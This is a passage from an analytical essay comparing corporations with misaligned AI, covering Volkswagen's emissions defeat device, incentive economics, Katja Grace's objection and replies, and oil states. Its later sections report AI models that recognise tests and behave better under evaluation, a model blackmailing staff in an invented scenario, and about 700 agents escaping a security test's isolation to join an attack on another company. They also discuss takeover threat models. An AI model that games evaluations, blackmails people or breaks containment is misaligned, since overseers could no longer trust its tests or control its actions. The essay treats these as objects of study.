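Speed is separate from cleverness. Miles distinguishes throughput, how much work a system completes in a given time, from latency, how long it takes to complete one item. Mailing a disk full of data may move more information per day than a slow internet connection, but the first byte takes days to arrive. A helpline with 600 staff who each spend ten minutes on a call can complete 3,600 calls an hour, or one every second. Each caller still waits ten minutes for an answer, and hiring more staff will not shorten that wait.

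How much a firm gains from extra staff depends on the work. Ten people can add up a thousand numbers much faster than one because each can take a hundred, but they cannot divide up a simulation in which every step depends on the one before. Firms can therefore have superhuman throughput, but their latency is at best the same as their members' and usually worse, since decisions have to wait for meetings. This weakness was not apparent in the World's game because the team had a day for each move. At ten seconds a move, its members would hardly have had time to vote, let alone consult Krush's tree.

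Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control firms, and Parliament's dealings with the East India Company fit his view. A superintelligent AI system could combine high throughput with very low latency, which no firm has done across the full range of its work. Governments have usually caught up with firms, but this is therefore weak evidence that they would catch up with such a system. Arbital also lists differences in motive, copying and self-improvement, which are separate reasons to doubt the comparison.

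For simplicity, Miles assumes that firms don't use AI themselves, but many already let software make fast decisions. In August 2012, a faulty trading program at the American broker Knight Capital lost the company more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The program kept trading while staff looked for the fault. As firms hand more decisions to software, governments will be less able to rely on firms being slow.

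## Volkswagen's emissions cheating and the claim that firms are misaligned

Software in Volkswagen's American diesel cars let them pass emissions tests even though they polluted heavily on the road. It worked as its designers intended, unlike Knight Capital's trading program, which did its damage by malfunctioning. Several writers claim that firms are already a kind of AI with a bad objective. The Volkswagen case is a good test of this claim because the company admitted the facts in court and investigators worked out in some detail who decided what.

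### The software and the road tests

Strict American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), exhaust gases that damage the lungs, took full effect for cars of the 2007 model year. To sell a new model, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA relies on laboratory tests in which the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds and stops.

According to the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen accepted as true, the company was designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. The project's supervisors realised that the engine could not both meet the new NOx limit and attract enough buyers. Their engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software that recognised the published test sequence. The software ran the emissions controls properly during a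 test but cut them back on the road, where NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit.

Audi's engineers did something similar with a larger engine, which cleaned its exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The cars used less of the fluid outside the laboratory, so they could have a smaller tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services.

The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 of the affected cars were sold in the United States. The smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, and the larger ones up to nine times. A German court put the number of affected vehicles worldwide at more than nine million, according to cash.ch's *VW-Dieselaffäre*.

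Volkswagen's cheating came to light through an effort to show that diesels could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group, wanted to persuade European lawmakers that low NOx emissions were feasible, and it thought that cars sold under the stricter American rules would provide the evidence. It gave West Virginia University a contract worth about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*.

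For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They also had two of the cars tested on rollers in a state laboratory.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
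| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit in the hills |

The road tests began with warm engines, so the cars should have run cleaner than in the laboratory, where the test starts cold. But the BMW exceeded the limit on a steep road without showing any such pattern elsewhere, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three vehicles.

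California's regulators spent more than a year asking Volkswagen to explain the results. Its employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. In 2014 the company offered owners a software update that it described as an improvement. The update made the cheating more precise by checking whether the steering wheel was turning, because drivers don't steer during emissions tests on rollers.

The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed supervisors' instructions and told the regulators that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. The company admitted the cheating two weeks later.

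### Who knew and what it cost

The Department of Justice identifies six supervisors by letters instead of names, all below Volkswagen's management board. Some junior engineers objected to the software in the autumn of 2006, and their objections reached the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a heated meeting in November, this supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Another heated meeting a year later, under a new head, ended the same way.

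In 2012 some of the cars began to break down. Engineers suspected that these cars had stayed in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. They explained the software to two more supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used. When Volkswagen was about to confess in 2015, one of its lawyers hinted that engineers should check their files before an order to preserve them took effect. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, though investigators later recovered many of them.

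Courts have not settled whether Volkswagen's management board knew of the cheating. American prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018 (Department of Justice, *United States v. Volkswagen*). German prosecutors say he knew of the software by May 2014, but he denies any responsibility (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). A German court has provisionally halted his case because of his health. The same court convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025 and sentenced two of them to prison, but the verdict is under appeal. The last large trial has since begun, with hearings planned until December 2028 (dpa-AFX, *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*).

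Volkswagen itself pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements. Under the rule from *New York Central*, it was liable for what its employees had done. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, civil penalties of $1.5 billion, and about $11 billion to compensate owners and reduce NOx. Its American costs eventually passed $20 billion, or more than $33,000 for each car. According to Connor, the company estimated its total costs at more than €30 billion.

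### Firms as AI with a bad objective

Kuipers argues that a firm is an artificial agent, using a standard textbook definition of an agent as something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A firm stores knowledge in its files and its employees' heads, makes plans, and carries them out. In slides for a talk, Kuipers calls the corporation "an AI". He adds that competition eliminates firms that fail to protect their wealth, so the remaining firms behave as though they wanted to survive. A robot has such a drive only if its design includes one, which is one reason he worries more about firms than about robots.

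In his view, a firm has no conscience either, because it cannot feel shame or guilt. Some firms obey the law only to avoid punishment and treat penalties as a cost of doing business.

Chiang argues in his essay that firms, like the AI people fear, lack insight, by which he means the ability to step back and notice that a goal is a bad one. The people who run firms are capable of insight, but he thinks capitalism does not reward them for using it. Volkswagen fits this description well, since its engineers saw the problem in 2006 and their superiors overruled them.

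The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, borrows Stross's phrase "slow AIs" and explains what he thinks drives them. Researchers train many AI systems with a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour so that training can reinforce what scores well. O'Reilly argues that shareholder value is a firm's reward function. Directors and executives are supposed to restrain the firm, but it pays them in share options, so they have the same reward function as the firm.

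His main example is Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. The company marketed the drug as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to weaken the warnings they planned to give doctors. It eventually faced consequences, but by then the opioid epidemic was well under way.

Purdue is a slightly odd example because a single family owned it and its shares were not publicly traded, so its managers were not trying to raise a share price. They were making money for owners who wanted it, and the people who suffered were outside the firm. Volkswagen also harmed the public, but its owners suffered too. An owner who wanted to prevent another case like Volkswagen's would start by supervising the managers more closely, which would have achieved nothing at Purdue.

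These writers agree that firms resemble the AI people fear, but they disagree about what to do. Kuipers sees little risk in AI itself and focuses on reforming firms. O'Reilly thinks AI systems will inherit the objectives of the firms that build them, so he wants to reform both, with compulsory registration and audits for powerful models. His position is easier to defend because it does not require AI to be harmless or firms to be superintelligent.

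### Why a measured target goes wrong

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied what happens when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks. Their work is part of the principal-agent theory that Hanson relied on.

Suppose a teacher is willing to do ten hours of extra work a week for a flat salary. She doesn't mind how she divides the time between drilling pupils for exams, which the school can measure, and teaching them to think, which it can't. Pupils need both, so we can model the value of her work as the hours spent on one times the hours spent on the other. If she splits her time evenly, the value is 5 × 5 = 25.

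The school now offers a small bonus for exam results. An hour of drill tires her as much as an hour of anything else and pays more, so she moves all ten hours to drill, and the value of her work falls to 10 × 0 = 0. A larger bonus might persuade her to work twelve hours, but 12 × 0 is still 0. The school would do better to pay no bonus, even though it can measure exam results perfectly. This conclusion depends on the two tasks competing for her time. If drilling also taught pupils to think, the bonus would do much less harm.

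Volkswagen's engineers were in a similar position. Regulators rewarded them for low NOx emissions in the laboratory, and customers rewarded them for cars with a big boot and infrequent services. Low emissions on the road earned no reward because nobody was measuring them.

O'Reilly's remedy is for firms and AI developers to pursue several goals adequately instead of maximising one, which is close to what Holmström and Milgrom would suggest. He compares money in a business to petrol in a car, which the driver needs but which is not the purpose of the trip. His advice is hard to follow because somebody still has to check whether a firm is doing adequately on the goals that are hard to measure.

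Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the economics of incomplete contracts to AI. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. The employee's contract is just as incomplete as the robot's reward function, but custom and the courts fill the gaps, and the employee has a fair idea of how. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers should expect to leave things out of any objective and look for ways to let AI systems draw on the same customs and laws.

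This explains the robot better than it explains Volkswagen. American law already addressed the difference between laboratory tests and normal driving. It treats a feature that weakens the emissions controls in normal driving as a "defeat device", and the EPA will not certify a car that has one, with exceptions for such things as protecting the engine from damage. Carder and colleagues mention that the EPA had sued Volkswagen over defeat devices as early as 1974, and settled for $120,000. The engineers understood the rule too. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the function was pure test-cheating and that they absolutely could not use it in the American project. A better-worded rule would therefore have made little difference, because the regulators had no way to detect that someone was breaking the existing one.

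### When cheating pays

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that proper emissions controls cost $1,000 a car and a firm plans to sell 500,000 cars, so cheating saves it *S* = $500 million. If the regulators catch it, it will pay a penalty of *F* = $4 billion. Where *p* is the probability that they catch it, a firm that cares only about money will cheat as long as

*p* × *F* < *S*, which here means that *p* < 0.125.

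If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is $400 million and cheating still leaves the firm $100 million better off on average. If the chance is 20 per cent, cheating leaves it $300 million worse off on average, so the firm installs the controls. Neither calculation includes the harm to people who breathe the exhaust.

A government can raise the penalty or the chance of detection, but limited liability caps the penalty. A firm worth $3 billion cannot lose more than that, and a 10 per cent chance of losing $3 billion does not outweigh a saving of $500 million. To deter the firm, the government then has to raise the chance of detection above one in six.

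The calculation also changes once the cars are on the road. The firm has already made its saving and must now choose whether to confess. Suppose a confession costs $2 billion, discovery still costs $4 billion, and the chance of discovery is now 30 per cent. Keeping quiet costs $1.2 billion on average, so the firm keeps quiet, although a 30 per cent chance of discovery would have stopped it from cheating to begin with. This may partly explain why Volkswagen's supervisors went on lying for more than a year after the road tests. In April 2014 employees had shown one of them what the fines might be.

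A large discount for confessing would help. The sentencing guidelines gave American prosecutors a range of about $17 billion to $34 billion for Volkswagen's fine. They took roughly 20 per cent off the bottom of the range for cooperation, then deducted the $11 billion the company had already agreed to pay. They also noted that the company had not come forward voluntarily.

Finally, the person who decides may have different incentives from the firm. Suppose the chance of detection is 20 per cent, high enough that the company should expect to lose money by cheating. A manager who will earn a $1 million bonus if the car sells, and lose $4 million if the fraud comes out, has an expected loss of $800,000, which is less than the bonus. He will cheat at the expense of the shareholders as well as the public.

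### Replies to the claim

People who claim that firms must put profit first usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan decision that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. Kuipers thinks people read too much into it. American courts generally presume that directors are acting in the company's interest, and directors may consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the long-term benefit to shareholders. Their duty to shareholders becomes much stricter when the sale of the company is inevitable, because they must then get the best price. Kuipers concludes that many firms do put profit first but could legally stop.

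Volkswagen's emissions cheating is hard to blame on the pursuit of shareholder value. Employee representatives fill half the seats on its supervisory board, and the German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the shareholder votes, so the company answers to the stock market less than most large American companies do. If the pursuit of shareholder value did not cause the cheating, rewriting company law to include other interests may not prevent similar misconduct.

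Another reply is that firms don't have goals in the way the claim requires, because managers have aims of their own. Deutschlandfunk's *VW-Dieselaffäre* (2026) reports that prosecutors in one of the current trials allege that the accused tried to maximize the company's profits to benefit through their salaries and bonuses. If that is right, the managers were not serving the owners, who bore most of the cost. But the allegation partly supports O'Reilly, who says that firms go wrong because they pay the people in charge according to the firm's own objective. The pay rewarded profit when the cars sold and depended too little on the fines that came years later.

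The remaining reply is that firms create much of the wealth people enjoy. Kuipers agrees, and adds that many of them are good neighbours. Volkswagen has provided millions of people with cars they wanted and a great many with jobs, and a few years of illegal pollution do not cancel that out. I think this shows that misalignment comes in degrees and that a somewhat misaligned firm can be well worth having, but not that firms would be as useful without supervision. Most of the rigged diesels became cleaner or left the road only because regulators forced Volkswagen to fix them or buy them back.

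### AI systems that recognise tests

An AI system could pass safety tests the way Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests, by behaving well only when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best model studied could often tell tests from real use. Given one example of each, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

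Recognising a test does harm only if it changes behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by researchers working with the AI company Anthropic, reported that its model Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in an invented scenario in 55 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it stated that it was in a test. This resembles the gap between Volkswagen's emissions on the road and in the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence than Thompson and colleagues had, because all the runs were in fact tests and what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

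The two gaps also have different origins. At Volkswagen, people designed the defeat device, argued about it in meetings and tried to destroy the evidence. In an AI system, a similar gap could arise without anyone intending it. If developers train a model whenever it fails a test, they reward both better behaviour in general and better recognition of tests, and they cannot tell from the test results which the model has learned. Volkswagen's 2014 update, presented as a repair, made its cars better at recognising tests, and well-meaning developers might accidentally do this to a model.

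Measuring emissions on the road exposed the cheating because the defeat device recognised tests by a few fixed cues, such as the published driving sequence and a steering wheel that didn't move. Carder and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use surprise test sequences or change the sequences periodically. AI developers can do much the same by varying their tests and by checking what their systems do in ordinary use, which is the closest equivalent to measuring a car on the road. A model that cannot tell whether it is being tested may even behave well all the time, much as the Volkswagens that stayed in test mode on the road ran cleaner, though those cars also broke down.

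But Volkswagen's cars exceeded the limit on nearly every journey, so testing a few cars was enough to reveal the problem. Suppose an AI system does something dangerous in only one use out of 10,000, when it has an unusually good opportunity. Someone who checks 1,000 uses at random has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. NOx is also easy to measure, whereas no instrument detects subtly dishonest advice. Developers do have the advantage that every copy of a model is the same, so if they find a fault in one copy, they know the others have it too.

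The road tests gave regulators a reason to question Volkswagen, but the company kept giving false answers until it needed certificates for its 2016 models and an employee disobeyed instructions. Employees of AI developers can disobey instructions too. But AI developers in the United States do not generally need a certificate to release a new model, so regulators there would have less to withhold while they waited for an honest answer.

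## Katja Grace's objection from corporations and the replies

Katja Grace took the usual three-step case for AI risk and replaced "AI system" with "corporation". The resulting argument looks about as plausible as the original, but hardly anyone believes its conclusion. For example, Volkswagen deceived regulators for years, yet few people concluded that carmakers might wipe out humanity. Grace thinks this reaction is awkward for people who fear AI.

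### The substitution

In the rewritten argument, corporations are likely to pursue goals, those goals will probably be disastrous for people, and corporations will be able to achieve them. Grace admits that a couple of parts of the original argument don't apply to corporations. For instance, machine learning does not produce them. But she thinks the argument can do without those parts.

Grace accepts that firms cause real problems, but people do not generally see those problems as a threat to human survival. The corporate version of the argument must therefore go wrong somewhere, and the AI version may go wrong in the same place. Perhaps a premise is weaker than it looks, or perhaps the argument depends on an unstated condition that AI would meet and firms do not. Grace concludes only that anyone making the argument has to identify the difference. She made the same demand in AI Impacts' *Argument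 for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024), a reference page she wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart. It calls the case for AI risk "suggestive but not watertight".

Some invented numbers show how big the difference has to be. Suppose someone gives each of the three steps a probability of 0.8, given the earlier ones. The probability of catastrophe from AI is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If the same person puts the chance of catastrophe from firms at 1 per cent and keeps the first two steps at 0.8, the third has to fall to about 0.016. They therefore need a reason why firms are about fifty times less likely to prevail than AI systems. Part of the gap could come from the second step instead, if the goals of firms are much closer to what people want.

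Some AI safety researchers agreed with Grace that arguments in their field often prove too much. One remarked that wolves with biological sniper rifles do not exist, even though evolution would have favoured them.

Others answered that firms are an existential risk. A commenter on AI Impacts' 2024 list *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which includes Grace's objection, thought it obvious that some corporations could threaten humanity if left unchecked. Another reader pointed out that corporations are building AI faster than anyone else, so a person who warned 500 years ago that firms would destroy life on Earth may yet be right. But if firms are deadly only because they build AI, this doesn't explain why firms without it have been tolerable.

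### What the people inside a firm prevent

One difference Grace considers is that firms consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent. Arbital argues that even tobacco companies, which have sometimes treated the outside world as a psychopath would, employ people who would balk at being turned into paperclips. Managers also have interests of their own, so an executive may pass up a profitable crime because he would be the one to go to prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get much of the benefit, while the employees who arranged it would take the greatest risks.

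Having humans inside a firm protects some people much better than others. The staff of the Dutch East India Company did not prevent its atrocities on the Banda Islands. Employees have the strongest reason to resist when the harm would fall on themselves. Human extinction is unusual because it would also kill the directors, the shareholders and their children. The people inside firms may therefore explain why no firm has tried to end humanity, even if they would not prevent almost any lesser crime.

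An AI system has no human members who would share in the harm it did. A firm that replaced its employees with software would gradually lose the protection that human members provide, much as some states treat their people worse when they need them less.

### Whether firms are too weak

The AI researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argue in a long reply to Grace that firms have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Any one firm employs a small fraction of the world's people. The firm might still be dangerous if its employees worked together extremely well, but they only partly agree on what they want, and poor coordination wastes much of their effort. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied more briefly that humans "can't stack into superintelligent corps". He added that if they could, someone would indeed need to give those firms human values.

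This reply has some support, since groups outperform individuals far more at some tasks than at others. But it can also be used against the original argument. Grace defines superhuman AI as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. If a firm with 100,000 employees is too weak to threaten humanity, a machine slightly cleverer than one person ought to be too weak as well. Her example is the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years, even though one of them was the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

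Jenner and Treutlein avoid the difficulty by changing the argument. They claim only that people will keep building more capable systems until one can overpower humanity, not that the first superhuman system could. They expect this because people will eventually want AI systems to do things that are harder than disempowering humanity. Some aims, such as preventing all disease, are very hard in themselves, and competition makes others harder over time. For example, if one party uses AI to place its election adverts, the other party needs an AI that can win against it.

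This version meets Grace's demand. If "AI" is replaced with "corporation", it becomes the claim that people will keep building more capable firms until one can overpower everybody else, and four centuries of company history give little reason to believe that. But the case for AI risk now depends on a forecast of how far AI will improve and how well people will keep up.

Another reader questioned the second part of that forecast. A modern soldier could defeat far more civilians than a soldier with a sword could, yet no single soldier can seize even a small city. Soldiers have to persuade other soldiers to join them, and most coups have trouble doing that. Similarly, an AI system that could conquer the world of 2022 might fail in a later world where people had other AI systems to help them and more experience of controlling AI.

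### Whether firms are too inconsistent

Grace also suggests that firms may not be coherent enough to be dangerous. An agent is coherent, roughly, if all its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. Arbital observes that the people in a firm work toward different goals, that executives are sometimes lazy despite competition, and that no one will do whatever it takes to keep the company alive. Such a firm misses many chances to get what it supposedly wants.

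This probably does not separate firms from AI. Grace points out that perfect coherence would take more computation than any physical system can do, and that an agent may try to become more coherent and fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is confused about oranges and decides to value them exactly as much as pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges, but its preferences are still circular because it prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Company reorganisations may fail in a similar way.

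AI Impacts adds that horses pursue goals without any zeal, and are plausibly more useful to their owners than zealous horses would be.

Jenner and Treutlein think coherence hardly matters. They argue that if all of humanity has so far failed to achieve an objective, a system that reliably achieves it must find a method nobody has thought of, and most such methods include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. The claim about what most methods include is the weakest part of the argument. Chess programs find winning moves that no human would, but they do not seek money or influence, because they can only make chess moves. The worry applies to systems that can act in the wider world, as a firm can.

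### Rivals and governments

Rivals are important according to Arbital, though Grace does not mention them. A firm has to deal with other firms of its own size, alliances of larger ones, governments, public opinion and trading partners, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff and are at least as clever. AI Impacts suggests that AI could face similar pressure. Companies are more competent than any individual, yet people avoid being overpowered by them, partly by choosing which ones to deal with. People could likewise watch which AI systems prove trustworthy and make the systems compete for users.

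Rival AI systems can protect people only if none gets too far ahead and they do not join forces. In an example from Arbital, the second-best AI project is two months behind the best. That would be a modest lead for a carmaker, but an AI system that could do research a hundred times faster than people could fit nearly 17 years of work into those two months. Copies of one model might also join forces more easily than two companies would, because they have more in common, though plotting in secret is hard for anyone.

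Another reply to Grace is that she compared AI with the wrong organisations. Governments are the most powerful organisations, so they should pose the greatest risks. They have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on their people. They also stop companies from keeping nuclear weapons, which some companies might well do if the law allowed it. If the inhabitants of a planet with no organisation larger than a family asked whether it would be safe to form bigger ones, it would be misleading to tell them about corporations and leave out governments.

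The reply's author is unsure whether the record of governments supports the argument for AI risk, since no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. But that record does weaken Grace's objection, which assumes that large, powerful, goal-seeking organisations cause only manageable trouble. This is much easier to believe of firms, which are subject to governments, than of governments with nuclear weapons.

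### Arbital's list and its charges

Arbital's article lists ways in which an AI system that wanted only paperclips could differ from a firm:

- It could improve its own algorithms. A firm cannot redesign its employees' brains, and its attempts to improve itself tend to end in bureaucracy.
- It could think much faster than people, while a firm is no faster than its members.
- It could enlarge a single mind, where a firm has to hire more people who then explain things to one another.
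- It could copy itself, and the copies would cooperate perfectly.
- It could gain such a lead that it no longer needed to bargain with anybody.
- It would be willing to kill everyone, including the people who built and ran it.

According to Arbital, anyone who thinks these differences matter should regard several common uses of the corporate analogy as fallacies. Saying that "corporations are superintelligences" is an example of the noncentral fallacy, which applies a word to an atypical case so that listeners apply their beliefs about typical cases to it. It can also be "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing whatever category gives the forecast it wants.

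Arbital calls the reassuring version of the analogy "precedented, therefore harmless", a phrase from Yudkowsky's (2017) *Harmless supernova fallacy*. In his example, someone argues that society could cope with a supernova because it already copes with hydrogen bombs, which also release a great deal of heat by fusing light elements. Arbital also accuses people who say that corporations are the real danger of "derailing" the discussion, unless they have first shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

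The article does not mention Grace, and its criticisms do not apply to her. She argues that the usual argument for AI risk would also imply that firms are dangerous. This requires only that firms satisfy the argument's premises, and she never claims that AI is safe because firms are. Similarly, if an astronomer said that supernovas are deadly because they release heat, a critic could fairly answer that kettles release heat too. The critic would be asking the astronomer to specify how much heat, not claiming that supernovas are harmless. Grace comes closer to the fallacy when she says that, if her objection matters, the result might be "something like the current world", with problems that people can keep under control. But she offers this as a possibility and still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

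The charge of "precedented, therefore harmless" does fit people who find the growth of corporations reassuring in itself. The charge of "derailing" is the weakest, because people can change the subject without being mistaken. For example, firms could be poisoning rivers whether or not superintelligence is dangerous.

### Firms and the AI systems of late 2026

Arbital's criticisms also depend on its list describing AI correctly. The table adds two more possible differences between firms and AI: the length of the tasks they can finish and the strength of their rivals.

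| Feature | Firms | Current AI | Hypothetical superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task | Projects that occupy thousands of people for years | Well-defined software tasks of 16 hours or more; weaker where judgement matters | Anything people can do, and much that they cannot |
| Copying | Slow, through hiring and training | Over 1,000 agents at once in one test | As many copies as there are computers to run them |
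| Serial speed | No faster than the members | Fast at single steps, but people direct most of the work | Far faster than people throughout |
| Self-improvement | Limited by human brains | Speeds up AI research at one developer, perhaps 1.7 times | Rapid, without human help |
| Cooperation | Partial | Partial | Perfect, by assumption |
| Rivals | Many of equal strength | Several developers with comparable systems | Possibly none |
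| Harm to its own members | Rare, because members resist | No human members; some models blackmailed staff in invented scenarios | Willing to kill everyone, by assumption |

The figures on task length come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR put this at about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in 2025. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

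METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One new task was to design tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

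There are other reasons to be careful with these numbers. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared the forecasts with data on real work. He reports that the length of task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time in OpenAI's own research grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart would suggest. Developing an airliner takes a firm a decade of work with vague goals and late feedback, and these results don't show that AI is close to doing that.

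Copying, by contrast, already happens. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a security test that was supposed to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, according to METR's investigation in August. Few firms could assemble 700 people so quickly. But about 500 agents did not join the attack, so even closely related systems do not yet cooperate perfectly.

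The evidence on self-improvement is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic had not found that AI had caused a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

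METR then published its own study of Anthropic on 5 November, after eleven weeks with the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the study found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72), so METR's result does not flatly contradict Anthropic's.

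METR warned that these numbers are very uncertain. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Test design could be one, since it is part of AI research and METR's staff had a low opinion of AI-designed tests.

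The same study also discusses informal polls in which some Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and noted that speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much. Part of this difference may arise because work has to wait for other people, which also slows ordinary firms.

These figures all describe Anthropic, a company with human employees that is getting better at improving some of the "minds" that work for it. Arbital contrasts firms, which cannot redesign their members, with AI, which can redesign itself. That contrast is less clear for a company that can retrain part of its workforce than it was when every worker was human.

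AI therefore already differs from corporations in that it can be copied and can do individual steps faster, and it has begun to speed up its own development, with people still in charge. It is still conjecture that AI systems would cooperate perfectly, gain a lead that no rival could counter, or be willing to kill everyone. Those three traits contribute most to making the hypothetical superintelligence deadlier than a firm, so the evidence as of 2026 only partly answers Grace's objection. It gives a reason to expect AI to outgrow the limits that have kept firms weak, but it does not yet show that any AI system could defeat everyone else.

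## Oil states and collective agents that need people less

People could lose most of their influence without any AI system defeating them, if existing governments and firms stopped needing them. Some governments have needed their people unusually little for decades because oil revenue funds them. Political scientists disagree about how this has affected democracy, and some writers on AI now use these countries to predict what will happen when machines do most of the work.

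### How oil could weaken citizens

In economics, rent is income above what it costs to produce something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. A rentier state gets a large part of its revenue from rents that foreigners pay. In Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya, oil has at times supplied more than half of the government's income. The "resource curse" is the idea that such wealth harms the country that has it, for example by making the government less accountable to its citizens.

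In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross collected proposed mechanisms for such an effect from studies of individual countries. One is that a government with oil can tax lightly, so its people have less reason to make demands and less to bargain with. If a tenth of all taxpayers refuse to pay, a government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes loses 8 per cent of its income, while one that gets 10 per cent from taxes loses only 1 per cent. In early modern England and France, rulers needed taxes, and the people who paid them demanded a say in return. John Waterbury disputed this account, arguing that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but had not led to demands for democracy.

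An oil-rich government can also pay for schools, hospitals and government jobs without asking citizens for much, and people who live comfortably may put less pressure on it. It can use its money to keep merchants, unions and other groups dependent on it, so that nobody can organise opposition.

If people demand democracy anyway, oil money can pay for repression. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

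The last mechanism, which doesn't involve the government, is that oil production employs few people, so a country can grow rich without developing the large skilled workforce that has often pushed for democracy elsewhere.

### Ross's comparison of 113 countries

Ross tested these ideas with data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most) and compared the score with the country's fuel exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. He controlled for income per head, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country had been before.

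Each additional percentage point of the economy that came from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. In Angola and Kuwait, fuel exports were worth about 45 per cent of the economy, which implies a score roughly 1.5 points lower. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and produces little rent for the state.

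Oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, so the two effects partly cancel. Take one of Ross's examples, a country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 each, which finds a field that exports $10 billion of oil a year. Its income per head rises to $2,220, and oil becomes 22.5 per cent of its economy. With Ross's estimates, the change in its score after five years is

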